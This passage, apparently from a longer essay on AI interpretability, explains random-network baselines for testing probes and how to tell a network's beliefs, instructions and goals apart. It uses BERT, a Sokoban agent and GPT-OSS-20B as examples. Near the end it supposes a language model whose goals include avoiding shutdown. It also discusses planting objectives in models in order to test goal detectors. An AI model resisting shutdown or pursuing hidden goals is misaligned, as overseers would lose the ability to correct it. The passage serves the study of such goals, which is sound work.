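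The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and see whether the trained one does better. If $n$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

If 4 out of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, $p$ is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

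*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model classified reviews better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words.

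Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones that read the board directly, which tests whether a probe could compute the agent's plan from the board alone. An untrained network of the same design would be a harder comparison, because it would mix information from neighbouring squares before the probe read it. However, they found that the probes' accuracy increased during training along with the agent's ability to benefit from extra time, which would be surprising if the plans came from the network's design alone. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with random weights would show how much of the map a probe can recover simply because the grid is in the prompt.

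A random baseline can rule out the explanation that the network learnt nothing relevant, but it can't help choose between two explanations that both require learning. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions, and says that researchers who still can't choose should report every explanation that fits.

### Belief, instruction or goal

Suppose a probe survives all these checks and reliably reads "the square at the top left" from an agent's activations. The agent may believe that the cheese is there, may have read an instruction to go there, or may want to be there. These would play different parts in its choices:

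| What the activations represent | When they should change | What editing them should do |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about where the cheese is | When the cheese moves | Send a cheese-seeker to the wrong place, and make a cheese-avoider keep away from it |
| An instruction to go to a square | When the prompt names another square | Redirect the agent only if it follows instructions |
| A goal of reaching the cheese | Rarely, whatever the maze or the prompt | Make the agent stop seeking cheese, wherever the cheese is |

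The grids that Mini and colleagues edited fit the first row best. The goal square in GPT-OSS-20B's map could fit either of the first two rows, because the prompt contained both the square's location and an instruction to go there. Similarly, a probe that detects the idea of shutdown in a language model might respond because avoiding shutdown is one of the model's goals, or because the word has just appeared in its input.

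Internal evidence can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the Sokoban agent uses a plan. When researchers use it to study goals, they often have to ask what a set of numbers inside the network is for, instead of which objective fits the behaviour. They can test their answers by intervening, which they could not do with Alice.

Goals may be harder to find than beliefs because they change less. To train a probe, researchers need examples in which the quantity they want to detect takes different values. The cheese's location varies from maze to maze, but if an agent pursues cheese in all of them, researchers have no activations from a different goal to compare. The preference may exist only in the strengths of the network's connections, not as a separate activation.

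To check whether a probe detects a network's goal rather than the scene or the instructions, researchers can hold those two constant and compare networks with different goals. They can use models with planted objectives, although the probe might learn to recognise traces of narrow training instead of the goal. To rule that out, they could edit the activations the probe reads to represent a new goal, then put the model in situations where the old and new goals call for different actions. If the activations represent the goal, the model should pursue the new one even when that requires means it never needed in training.
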